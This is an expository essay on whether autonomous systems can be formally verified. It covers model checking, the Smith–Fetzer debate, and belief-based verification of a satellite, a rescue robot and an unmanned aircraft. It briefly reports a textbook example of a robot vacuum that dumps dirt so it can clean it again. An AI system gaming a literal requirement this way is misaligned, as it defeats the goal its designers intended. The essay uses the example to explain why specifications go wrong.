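# Can autonomous systems be fully verified when no model covers every situation they will meet?

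## What a proof about a machine establishes, and what it assumes

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides what to do and when without a human approving each step. Examples include driverless cars, some drones, some spacecraft, and programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Since nobody checks each decision as it happens, engineers look for assurance beforehand. The strongest kind is formal verification, which proves by mathematical or exhaustive methods that a described system satisfies a precisely stated property. Researchers have applied it to compilers, operating systems and computer hardware. It is less clear whether anyone can fully verify an autonomous system, because a proof about the system's effects needs a description of its surroundings, which its designers know only in part.

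The specification is the precisely stated property that sets out what the system must or must not do. The environment model is the description of the outside world that a proof or simulation uses. Unlike verification, validation means checking that the specification and the assumptions behind it are right for the real use. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, express the difference as two questions for an engineer: "Did I build the system right?" for verification, and "Did I build the right system?" for what they call validity.

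### Checking every state of a small machine

Model checking, the form of verification easiest to follow by hand, automatically searches every reachable state of a finite description for one that breaks the specification. Fisher and Dennis explain it in their lecture slides, *Verifiable Autonomy*, with a program of a few lines. The program picks a whole number x from 1 to 4 at random. While x is not 2, it adds 1 if x is below 2 and subtracts 1 if x is above 2. The specification is that x will eventually equal 2.

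The program has only four possible runs. A run that starts at 2 stops at once, a run from 1 steps up to 2, a run from 3 steps down to 2, and a run from 4 passes through 3 on the way to 2. A model checker can verify this without an explanation of why the program works. It negates the specification to describe a bad run, one in which x never equals 2, and checks every run of the program against that description. If a run matches, the tool reports it as a counterexample so that the engineer can find the fault. Here no run matches, so the specification holds for every starting value, whereas testing would have tried only some of them.

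Real programs have far more states, and much of the work is keeping the search manageable. The tool that Fisher and Dennis describe runs the actual program code on a modified virtual machine, which can back up to each earlier choice and take the other branch. This takes minutes or hours, while tools that search a simplified description of the program take seconds. The main alternative is deductive proof, in which the engineer writes the system down as a logical formula and derives the specification from it.

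Even this small example assumes that x starts as a whole number from 1 to 4. Suppose instead that a sensor supplied the starting value and the program could store fractions. If the reading were 2.5, x would alternate between 2.5 and 1.5 forever and never equal 2. The proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to that starting value.

### If φ, then ψ

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem about an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The engineer supplies the statements that φ (phi) and ψ (psi) stand for. In the example, φ is "the starting value is a whole number from 1 to 4" and ψ is "x will equal 2 at some moment". Each condition in φ is an environmental assumption, which means it must hold in the outside world for the guarantee to apply. If φ is false, the theorem remains true, but it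 implies nothing about what the system will do.

A verified system can therefore still do harm in two ways, one of which is that φ is false of the world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and radar signals were bouncing back from it. The people who conferred about the alarm disbelieved it, partly because the system was new and partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack. No one had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argued that a proof would have given no reason to expect the problem to be discovered, because the designers would have written the specification in terms of the same model, which left out the moon.

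The requirement ψ can also be wrong. Russell and colleagues use an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. Engineers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, but the robot can empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The robot does very well by the requirement as written, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

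Smith gives an even smaller example. A programmer wants to factor whole numbers and specifies that, given C, the program must return two numbers A and B whose product is C. The programmer proves the program correct, enters 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then revises the specification to forbid 1, but the next version may return −1 and −14.

The two kinds of failure can also combine. Russell and colleagues point out that a system may do damage because it satisfies ψ when φ fails, even though the same ψ would have been harmless had φ held. "When in doubt, stop and stay put" is a good rule for a vehicle on an ordinary road but a terrible one on a railway crossing. Engineers also cannot prove that ψ is the right specification, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against. They have to validate it by judgement and trial.

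### Why φ never lists every situation

The condition φ does not need to list situations one by one. For example, "the starting value is a whole number" covers infinitely many cases. But it is hard to find a condition that is true of everything the system will meet and also strong enough to prove the ψ that people care about. If φ is weak enough to allow for anything, an engineer can prove only properties of the machine's own workings, but strengthening it to get a result about the world risks making it false in some situation the system meets. Traditional software mostly avoids this problem because, as Russell and colleagues note, its correctness is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on. Robots also have to deal with surroundings for which there is no such model.

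Distance, speed, friction and light vary continuously, but a model checker needs a finite description, so someone has to decide which ranges of values to treat as the same. Mathematicians can also reason about continuous motion directly, using differential equations, but those equations are simplifications too. Fisher and Dennis remark that engineers typically rely on testing for the parts of a system that deal with the physical surroundings, because those surroundings are so complex.

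Other people's choices are even harder to model. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise wrote that a good model of a single computer user would have to include her beliefs about the program, her likely desires and her physical abilities. He called modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. A driverless car has to deal with thousands of people, who aren't even its users.

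Science is incomplete as well. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) points out that a theorem about planets or black holes is actually about a mathematical model of them, and that nobody can show such a model to be right. Newton's laws, for example, are accurate enough to land a man on the moon but useless for describing an electron. Paulson quotes the physicist Eugene Wigner's remark that every empirical law has the "disquieting quality" that we do not know its limitations.

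A specification can also omit requirements that nobody thought of. Smith asks his reader to write a contract for the supply of refrigerators. It might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a limit on power, a price and a volume. It would probably not say that the refrigerator must not weigh more than a ton or throw projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens. Nor would it say that the buyer must not run a toaster inside it, turn it upside down or use it in outer space. People reading the contract would assume all this from common sense, which the programs of 1985 did not have.

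More careful designers might have remembered the moon, but that would have fixed only one omission. When the moonrise problem first came to light, Smith reports, an attempt to override it failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. On another occasion, an operator loaded a spare computer with a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack. The spare happened to take over when the main computer ran into a problem, and for some tense moments the staff mistook the simulation for a real attack.

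### Smith, Fetzer and the replies

Smith built a general argument on these cases. A computer works on representations, and every representation depends on a model that keeps some features of its subject and drops the rest. Models have to be partial or nobody could use them, but an action affects the whole subject. A medical program may represent a patient as a weight and an age, but the drug goes into the whole patient. Logicians have an exact theory of how programs relate to models, but no theory of how models relate to the world. A "proof of correctness" covers only the relation between program and model. It shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible, and Smith wanted his colleagues to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulation also runs on a model.

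Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer made a stronger claim. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had attacked program proofs on sociological grounds, arguing that mathematicians read and test one another's proofs, while nobody wants to read a long and boring proof about a program. Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) argued instead from the difference between algorithms and running programs. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes events in a physical machine, and people can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". He was arguing against C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that one could in principle deduce from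 a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, calling it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*). They said he had attacked a straw man, because verification researchers did not claim an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had, in substance, claimed one. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive.

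Both Fetzer and his critics had a case. In an acrimonious newsgroup exchange, *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (Fetzer and Martin, 1990), Fetzer's critic Charlie Martin quoted books from 1982 and 1985 in which verification researchers had already spelled out the limits of verification, including that every proof depends on hardware obeying the laws of nature. Yet Martin also reported that the eminent researcher Hoare had said in print that a proven program needs no more tests, a view Martin called folly. Fetzer's target was therefore not entirely a straw man. Fetzer said in the same exchange that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

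Even Hoare's 1969 sentence included a condition, "in any given environment", which Barwise left out when he quoted it. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out the omission. Barwise replied that the missing words do not settle the question, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right that the proof is impossible. If he meant the description, the proof is possible, but only as useful as the description is accurate.

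Ladkin (2019) offers a much shorter refutation in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification rules nothing out, the proof takes one step. The argument is logically sound, and it also shows that a successful proof may be worth little.

The remaining dispute was over how much the model differs from the physical thing. For the computer itself, the defenders of verification have the stronger case. William Bevier and two colleagues, in a letter Barwise quotes, argued that a physical logic gate differs so little from its mathematical counterpart that Fetzer's objection has no practical weight. Later experience with seL4, the core of an operating system, supports them. Its developers have verified all its functions but, according to Paulson, still test unverified configurations, timing, and whether the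 programming interface is the one they meant to provide. He writes that bugs do not seem to turn up in the verified code.

Barwise, who thought program verification "an extremely useful tool", distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system. The second requires a reliable model of the environment and the users, and he observed that many bugs in everyday software come from failing to anticipate some situation of use. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a magazine column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that complete discrete models of complex physical systems do not exist. The blogger egdaylight, who quotes the column, groups her with Smith.

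### Three senses of "fully verified"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, drafted a reply to Fetzer, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), that uses an example to distinguish the things people may mean by a full proof. He imagines a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land, detects whether the last aeroplane has cleared the runway, and tells pilots to land, slow down or follow another aircraft.

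"Fully verified" may mean that a proof covers every state of the program. For example, such a proof could establish that, whatever inputs arrive, the program never clears an aeroplane to land while its own data show the runway as occupied. Whether a program has such a property is, according to McCarthy, a purely mathematical question, and one can settle it from the program's text and the rules of the programming language.

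The phrase may also mean that a proof covers every state of a model that contains both the program and a mathematical theory of sensors, radios, pilots and aeroplanes. The theorem is then that no two aeroplanes in the model ever collide. This is also a mathematical claim, provided that somebody has written down such a theory. The theorem's φ is much longer, because it includes the assumptions that the sensors detect correctly, the messages get through, the pilots obey, the aeroplanes work, and no aircraft outside the system enters the airspace.

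Alternatively, the phrase may mean that every outcome in the world is safe, at a real airport, on every day the program is in service. Passengers want this, but a theorem alone cannot establish it. It follows from the proof about the model only if the model is faithful in every respect that matters, and the evidence for that comes from observation. McCarthy thought that any discussion of such programs was "doomed to confusion" if it failed to separate their outputs from their effects.

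### Beliefs and intentions in a program

The landing program acts on its data about the runway, and the data can be wrong. In many autonomous systems, one component, the decision-maker, makes the high-level choices, while others handle sensing and motor control. Researchers often program the decision-maker in terms borrowed from human reasoning. A belief is what the system represents as true of itself and its surroundings, whether or not it is true, such as "the runway is clear" after a sensor reading. An intention is a goal that the system has committed to and has chosen a way of pursuing, such as "bring in the next aeroplane by clearing it to land". Beliefs and intentions in this sense are entries in the program's memory and don't imply consciousness. A model checker can inspect them just as it inspects the value of x, so engineers can specify, for example, that the program never intends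 to clear an aeroplane unless it believes the runway is empty. They can prove such a specification without a faithful model of the runway. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues therefore proposed verifying what a system chooses given its beliefs, and examining the accuracy of those beliefs separately.

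## A rescue robot, a satellite and an unmanned aircraft: verifying decisions instead of outcomes

Engineers can verify a machine's choices separately from their effects only if the machine makes its choices in one identifiable place. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe a layered design that many unmanned aircraft, robots and satellites share. The bottom layer is the hardware, including the engines, sensors and moving parts. The middle layer is continuous control, such as an autopilot making constant small adjustments. The top layer is the decision-maker. On an unmanned aircraft, it picks the destination and the autopilot flies there. The decision-maker becomes active again only if the destination changes, a fault develops or something unexpected happens.

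Engineers can test the hardware in real surroundings and study the control layer with mathematics and simulation. Fisher, Dennis and Webster reserve formal verification for the decision-maker, because it has far fewer states to search. A control system deals with quantities that vary continuously, but a decision-maker's choices usually depend only on whether a value has crossed a threshold. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite whose control system works with readings such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3", which a separate program turns into beliefs such as "a thruster is broken".

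It is unclear how many real systems follow this design. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said he had only anecdotal evidence, because companies' internal designs are hard to learn about. Engineers in the aerospace and car industries had given him the impression that use of the design was growing. He also said the group wanted to keep the decision-maker as small as possible, since formal verification takes a lot of resources and verifying a very large one would probably be infeasible. Planning, for instance, stays in the lower layers, so the proof does not cover it. The decision-maker chooses among the plans those layers return.

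### Programs with beliefs, goals and plans

With ordinary software, engineers want to know what a program does and when. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that with autonomous software they often also need to know why the program chose one action over another. Because a neural network's reasons are often opaque, the three prefer a decision-maker that has explicit reasons and can report them. The most common way to build one is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. A BDI program has beliefs, intentions and long-term goals, which the design calls desires.

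The group writes its decision-makers in Gwendolen, a BDI language meant for verification. The programmer supplies some initial beliefs and a set of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, the trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the program believes it has money and does not believe it has food. The steps are to take on the goal of going to the shop, buy food, take on the goal of going home, eat, and store the belief that it has eaten. The decision-maker passes the buying to a lower layer.

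To check Gwendolen programs, the group built AJPF, an extension of Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA's Ames Research Center. AJPF runs the actual program and tries every branch. Its specifications can refer to what the program believes (written B), intends (I) or does (A). "B f" is true if f follows from the program's stored beliefs. "I f" is true if f is one of the program's goals and the program has selected a plan that can achieve it. An engineer can therefore distinguish between an aircraft that is taxiing, one that believes it is taxiing and one that intends to taxi.

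### Moving the specification inside the machine

A traditional safety specification has the form □¬bad, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". To prove that nothing bad ever happens, an engineer needs a model of everything that could cause the bad event. Dennis and colleagues replace this formula with □B¬bad, which means "at every moment, the system believes that nothing bad is happening". Similarly, they replace ◇good, "something good eventually happens", with ◇B good, "the system eventually believes that something good has happened".

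The new kind of specification also limits what the system may intend. With g standing for any goal, Fisher, Dennis and Webster give this rule:

B(g ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I g

If the system believes that achieving g will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend g. For example, the program that clears aeroplanes to land must not intend to clear the next one if it believes that doing so will lead to a collision. But the rule permits a clearance that will cause a collision, as long as the program doesn't foresee it.

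These specifications mention only the contents of the program's memory. The engineer weakens the conclusion ψ of the theorem "if φ, then ψ" until the assumptions φ can be almost empty. But □B¬bad would also be true of a program that believed all was well regardless of its sensor readings. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore replace the question of whether a system is correct with two tasks. The first is to show that the system makes only correct choices given its beliefs about its environment, and the second is to analyse how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. They state that their guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its overall effects. David Jilk disputes how much such guarantees are worth.

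### Imperfect models and competent people

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for verifying choices. The practical one is that no model of the real world is perfect, so nobody can say for certain what effect an action will have.

Dennis and colleagues add that detailed models tend to hide their assumptions. People who build such models have to simplify, and the simplifications end up deep in the code, where users and sometimes even the builders overlook them. Any guarantee derived from the model then depends on conditions that are hard to identify. Dennis and colleagues would rather prove a weaker statement and write every further assumption into the theorem, where readers can see it. Explicit assumptions also provide specific conditions that a program called a runtime monitor can check during operation.

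The other reason is that people already judge one another this way. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster, we regard someone as acting safely if they have considered all the information they have and competently made the decision they believe is the safest possible. Aviation relies on a similar judgement. As Webster, Fisher and colleagues explain in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the manufacturer of an ordinary aircraft has to certify the aircraft but not the pilot, because the rules are based on the assumption of a suitably qualified crew. The safety analysis also relies on the pilot trying to keep the aircraft safe. When a program replaces the pilot, the manufacturer has to show that the program's decisions don't endanger anyone. Fisher, Dennis and Webster see this as an advantage because engineers can examine a program's intentions in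 detail, whereas they have to assume that a pilot's are good.

The same approach distinguishes knowing from unknowing harm. If a robot causes an accident, its stored beliefs show whether it knew of the danger. The researchers call the robot "innocent" if its beliefs were simply not accurate enough. It is more serious if the robot believed the action was dangerous and took it anyway, and they remark that few safeguards can protect people from a "vindictive" robot. They think the most crucial part of verification is showing that the system never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. Engineers will then know that if an unsafe situation does arise, the cause lies in the system's picture of its surroundings.

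The comparison with people supports only part of this view, because we don't excuse every honest mistake. A pilot who never looks out of the window is to blame for what she fails to see. Aviation authorities test pilots' eyesight as well as their judgement. If engineers take human pilots as the standard, they have to verify both the system's decisions and the accuracy of its beliefs, and they can't postpone the second task indefinitely.

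### A search robot with two squares

Some of a decision-maker's beliefs come from outside, so the checker has to supply them. Dennis and colleagues first read the program to list every perception it can react to. They then write a stand-in for the world that returns a random selection from the list whenever the program requests perceptions. AJPF explores every option at each random choice, so the program is checked against every combination of perceptions on the list. If n perceptions can each be present or absent, each request has 2ⁿ possible results.

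A robot with two squares to search is small enough to check by hand. It is a reduced version of a program in which Dennis and colleagues send a robot to look for earthquake survivors. The robot visits the left square and then the right one, and in each it takes one reading, which tells it either that it sees a human or that it doesn't. If it sees nobody, it records the square as empty and moves to any square it has not yet checked. Once it believes that every square is empty, it concludes that the area is empty. If it sees a human, it records that it has found one and stops searching. The specification is that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes it has found a human or believes the area is empty:

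□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Two yes-or-no readings give four combinations, but the robot stops after a yes, so yes–yes and yes–no produce the same run and only three runs need checking. In the first, the robot sees a human on the left, believes "found" and may leave. In the second, it sees nobody on the left but a human on the right, and again ends with "found". In the third, it sees nobody in either square, records both as empty, concludes that the area is empty and may leave. The specification holds in all three runs, so the checker would report success. On the three-by-three grid that Dennis and colleagues used, one reading per square would give 2⁹ = 512 combinations but only ten different runs: one for each square where the first sighting could occur and one with no sighting.

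Suppose a survivor lies under the rubble in the right-hand square and the sensor misses her. The readings are no–no, the robot leaves, and the specification still holds. Fisher, Dennis and Webster do not consider the system incorrect, because it made the best decisions it could with the information it had.

The specification can also be too weak for reasons unrelated to sensors. Suppose a programming mistake makes the robot conclude after one blank reading that the whole area is empty. It leaves without visiting the right-hand square but still satisfies the formula, because it believes the area is empty. A second specification from Dennis and colleagues would catch the mistake. It requires a robot that never believes it sees a human to eventually believe it has visited every square. Engineers who verify choices must therefore still judge whether they have specified the right conditions on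 those choices.

Feeding the program every combination of perceptions gives an over-approximation, a description that covers everything the real world could present to the system and usually more. In a program for a car's cruise control, Dennis and colleagues included the case where the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. They point out that even this case may be needed, because a faulty sensor could report it. But the combinations contain only perceptions that the program can react to. If the robot has no perception for a gas leak, no combination will include one, and the proof will not show that anything is missing.

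### From believing to finding

To show that the robot will actually find a human, and not just believe it has, Dennis and colleagues add assumptions about the world to what the checker has already proved. They assume that the robot believes it sees a human if and only if it is in the human's square, that it believes it has reached a square if and only if it is there, and that the human stays still. Together with the specification about visiting every square, these assumptions imply that the robot will eventually find the human. An automatic prover confirmed the argument for the three-by-three grid.

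The proof fails if the human can move. In the two-square example, the human may cross from right to left while the robot crosses from left to right, and the robot will then record both squares as empty even though its sensor and motors worked perfectly. The theorem explicitly assumes that the human stays still, so rescuers who read it can see that it doesn't cover someone who can walk.

The same method extends to teams. Dennis and colleagues add a second robot that lifts rubble. The checker shows that the searching robot sends a message if it finds a human, and separately that the lifting robot will come to believe the human is free if it receives that message. Neither result covers the radio link, but if messages always arrive, the two results together imply that whenever the searching robot finds a human, the lifting robot will eventually believe the human is free. Checking the robots one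 at a time is quicker because the checker doesn't have to search every combination of their states.

In a more realistic version, the lifting robot keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. Nobody can prove that the robot will ever believe the human is free, because the rubble might never clear. The checker can still prove that if the robot believes there is a human at a certain place, it will eventually intend to free her, unless it already believes she is free.

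### The satellite

Dennis and colleagues wrote the small rescue programs to illustrate the method. The satellite program is stronger evidence because it came from a satellite control project whose programmers did not initially have verification in mind. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and is in range of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so there is good reason to let it make some decisions alone. The program had to take a satellite to its place in a formation and keep it there, even if a fuel line broke.

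An engineer would like to prove □B on_path, meaning that the satellite always believes it is on its path. Fisher, Dennis and Webster explain that this is impossible without an unrealistically strong assumption about the environment, because something may push the satellite off. Fuel escaping from a broken line can do so. What they aim to show is that if the satellite leaves its path it will eventually recognise the fact, and that it will then intend to return. Whether it recognises the fact depends on its sensors, which engineers have to analyse separately. The checker can prove the rest:

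B¬on_path ⇒ ◇I on_path

The proof shows that whenever the satellite believes it is off its path, it will eventually intend to get back on, though the attempt might fail.

To prove that the satellite succeeds, engineers need assumptions about the layers below. They assume that whenever the satellite carries out a planned move to its path, it will eventually believe it has arrived, and that while it carries out the procedure for staying on the path, it will continue to believe it is there. From these assumptions, the checker proves that from some moment on the satellite always believes it is on its path. If the thrusters can develop faults that nobody can repair, a weaker result still holds. Eventually, either the satellite always believes it is on its path or it has told ground control about the problem.

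Failed proofs were also useful. Fisher, Dennis and Webster tried to verify that, under suitable conditions, the satellite would always eventually get onto its path, and the checker found runs in which it did not. In one, the satellite was already returning to its path when it received a request to move somewhere else. Its goals and plans then interacted so that it tried to go to two places at once.

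Dennis and colleagues report other gaps of this kind. For example, the program had no plan for learning that another thruster had broken after it had already aborted a manoeuvre, or for a repaired thruster reporting a fault again. The programmers had tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that introduced hardware failures, and on physical models in a test facility, where people pushed the satellites off course by hand. These tests had not revealed the errors, which the programmers corrected by adding new plans. Finding errors that testing missed may be the strongest practical argument for the method, since it doesn't depend on any philosophical view about beliefs.

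Dennis and colleagues ran the searches on a laptop with a dual-core processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. Their results show that the searches grew quickly.

| What the checker proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no thruster failures: it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster that can fail but is always repairable: it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
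| One satellite, three thrusters that can fail: it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader of four satellites: it eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites: whenever it believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they have formed a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

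Each result also depends on stated assumptions, such as that the planner responds when the satellite requests a route, or that the other satellites respond to their leader. Adding possible failures of three thrusters multiplied the number of states by about 500. When Dennis and colleagues tried to extend the result about repairable failures from one thruster to all three, the search became too large to set up in a reasonable time. In most of the experiments, they also had to restrict the perceptions to a chosen list, which they publish with each result. The checker explored every combination of the perceptions on that list, but not of everything the satellite could perceive.

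### The aircraft and the Rules of the Air

It is hard to say what it means for a program to decide as well as a human pilot, so Webster and colleagues started from the Rules of the Air, about 15,000 words of British regulations that pilots have to follow. They chose three rules. When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, "each shall alter its course to the right". Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

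They wrote a decision-maker for an unmanned aircraft with 44 plans in Gwendolen and translated each rule into a statement about its beliefs. The collision rule became

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

AJPF verified three formulas about the program's beliefs. The first requires that whenever the program believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes its own direction is to the right. Under the formula for the aerodrome rule, if the program believes it is changing heading near an aerodrome and doesn't believe anyone has told it otherwise, it does not believe its direction is to the right. The taxiing formula requires that whenever the program believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance. The formulas include the aircraft's direction only as a belief. Whether the aircraft actually turns right depends on the flight controls, which the proof doesn't cover.

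The first two rules can conflict when an aircraft meets another head-on while turning near an aerodrome. The program normally gives priority to avoiding a collision. To test the method, Webster and colleagues deliberately removed that priority, a mistake a programmer might easily make. The aircraft would then start turning right to avoid the other one, but turn left again to follow its route. The checker found the fault when they verified the collision rule.

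A competent pilot sometimes breaks the rules. If the other aircraft lowers its left wing, this suggests that it is about to turn left. Turning right, as the rule says, would then take both aircraft to the same side and greatly increase the danger of a collision, so the sensible choice is to turn left too. Webster and colleagues added plans for this to the program, along with perceptions of what the other aircraft seemed to intend. The improved program no longer satisfied the original formula, so they replaced it with separate formulas for cases where the other aircraft intends to turn right, intends to turn left or has an unknown intention. The program satisfied all the new formulas. Because the engineers rewrote the specification to fit the better behaviour, the proof relies on their judgement of what good flying is.

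Webster and colleagues give no state counts for these checks, but they say that verifying a property of the Gwendolen program took minutes or hours. Verifying a simpler version of the decision-maker, which they wrote for the general-purpose model checker SPIN, took milliseconds. That version had no built-in notion of belief or intention, so the richer specifications required the slower Gwendolen checks.

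In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties, some from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts on airmanship. One property is that the aircraft checks its fuel before it starts to taxi. Three differently worded rules about collisions became the same formula, under which a program that believes another aircraft is on a collision course will eventually believe that it has switched to emergency avoidance. The formula no longer includes turning right. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner will choose a path to the right, that the flight controls will follow it, and that the sensors are always accurate. Each assumption may be reasonable, but whether the aircraft avoids a collision depends largely on them.

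Some rules are hard to reduce to beliefs. One forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and Webster and colleagues apply the same distance to other aircraft. When they express this rule in terms of beliefs, the program reacts if a sensor warns that the aircraft is in danger of coming that close. They also built an environment model with the speed, heading and position of two aircraft approaching each other head-on at constant altitude. In this model the checker could compute the distance between the aircraft, and it confirmed that the distance never fell below 500 feet. The first check followed a single run, with a sensor that could detect the other aircraft 20,000 feet away. They then reduced the detection range in steps of one metre, down to about 16,700 feet, and verified the rule across those values. This proof concerns outcomes, but only in a model with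 one intruder on one course.

### Joining the two tasks

A proof about decisions and a proof about physical motion can also support each other. Dennis and colleagues show this with a cruise control that has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Loos and colleagues had defined when the distance is safe, using the cars' positions, speeds and braking limits and the reaction time. They had proved that cars will not collide if they accelerate freely only when this condition holds and otherwise brake. Their proof treated the decision-maker as a set of permitted choices. Dennis and colleagues wrote an actual decision-maker, which also tries to drive at the speed limit, and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe.

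Together the two proofs support the conclusion that the car won't run into the one ahead, if the belief "safe" is correct and the cars move as the equations describe. Both proofs are needed, because one shows that the condition prevents crashes and the other shows that the program follows it. Dennis and colleagues assume that the belief linking the two proofs is accurate, and leave it to other engineers to establish this.

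Sensors make mistakes, so an assumption that a belief is always correct will often be false. Dennis and colleagues would like to prove statements that include probabilities. For example, if sensor readings and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, they might prove that the system avoids believing it is in a bad state 97% of the time. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, takes a step in this direction. It models a sensor that detects an aircraft approaching head-on 95% of the time, and uses PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities, to calculate how often the unmanned aircraft would fail to turn right. Regulators need such figures because they require failures with more severe consequences to be rarer. But someone still has to measure the sensor's 95% detection rate, and the measurement holds only for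 conditions similar to those of the test.

Fisher told Muehlhauser that the group was trying to combine probability and timing with beliefs and intentions. For example, they wanted to prove that when someone asks a robot a question, there is at least an 80% probability that it will believe the request has been made and then intend to reply within 30 seconds. At the time, the group could verify either beliefs and intentions or probabilities, but not both. Fisher, Dennis and Webster also said in 2013 that they had not considered planning or learning in any detail. If a program learns new plans after it has been verified, the verification may no longer apply.

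### Who took the idea up

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark adopted the idea in their survey of research priorities. They suggest that when designers know a robot's surroundings only in part, it may be practical to verify that the system acts correctly given what it knows, which avoids the problem of modelling the real environment. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about more general machines in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. If a system is to work in many fields, including some its designers never considered, people can't verify that it behaves safely in all of them, so they must verify what it is trying to do.

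The original group has since worked mainly on certification, a regulator's approval of a system for use. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, considers systems for fields such as aviation, manufacturing, healthcare and cars, where developers often have to verify a system against a regulator's requirements. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, proposes a roadmap towards guidelines for regulators and illustrates it with cases from seven fields. Dennis and Fisher also wrote a book on the approach, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023).

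Webster and colleagues write that showing a program's decisions conform to the Rules of the Air does not provide enough evidence to certify an aircraft. It would be one piece of evidence, and engineers would still have to certify the sensors, the moving parts and the flight controls, both separately and together. If an existing aircraft's control software is not written in Gwendolen, engineers have to rewrite its decision-making in that language before they can check it, and the proof applies to the original software only if the rewritten version matches it accurately.

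## An agent with provably good intentions: the objection that nothing follows about outcomes

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, objects to verifying choices separately from their effects. The paper gives the example of a machine containing a component with two possible outputs, "Good" and "Bad", which stand for choosing a good action and choosing a bad one. The developers build the component to output "Good" every time, and they can prove that it does in a line or two because its program contains no instruction to output anything else. The output has some influence on the rest of the machine, but other parts determine what the machine actually does, and verifying the component's choice treats all of that as a mere consequence. Jilk remarks that the developers have created "an agent with provably good intentions", but their proof doesn't show that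 the machine will act well.

Jilk thinks the decision-makers of Fisher, Dennis and Webster have more substance than the always-Good component, because their programs have goals, plans and beliefs that steer a satellite or an aircraft. He places a proof about them somewhere between a proof about that component and a proof about the whole machine. He objects that such a proof leaves out the hard part, which is how the machine interprets its sensor readings and turns a choice into movement. He was writing mainly about general artificial intelligence, a machine able to work in any field, and about writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, who had used words like "ensure" when discussing its safety.

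### A robot without a heat sensor

The specification □B¬bad, which requires a system to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, has a similar weakness. Dennis and colleagues paraphrase it as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The paraphrase is weaker, since a program that has no beliefs about danger satisfies it but fails the formula. Their checker can test the paraphrase directly but not the formula, because its specification language allows B only in front of simple statements without a "not".

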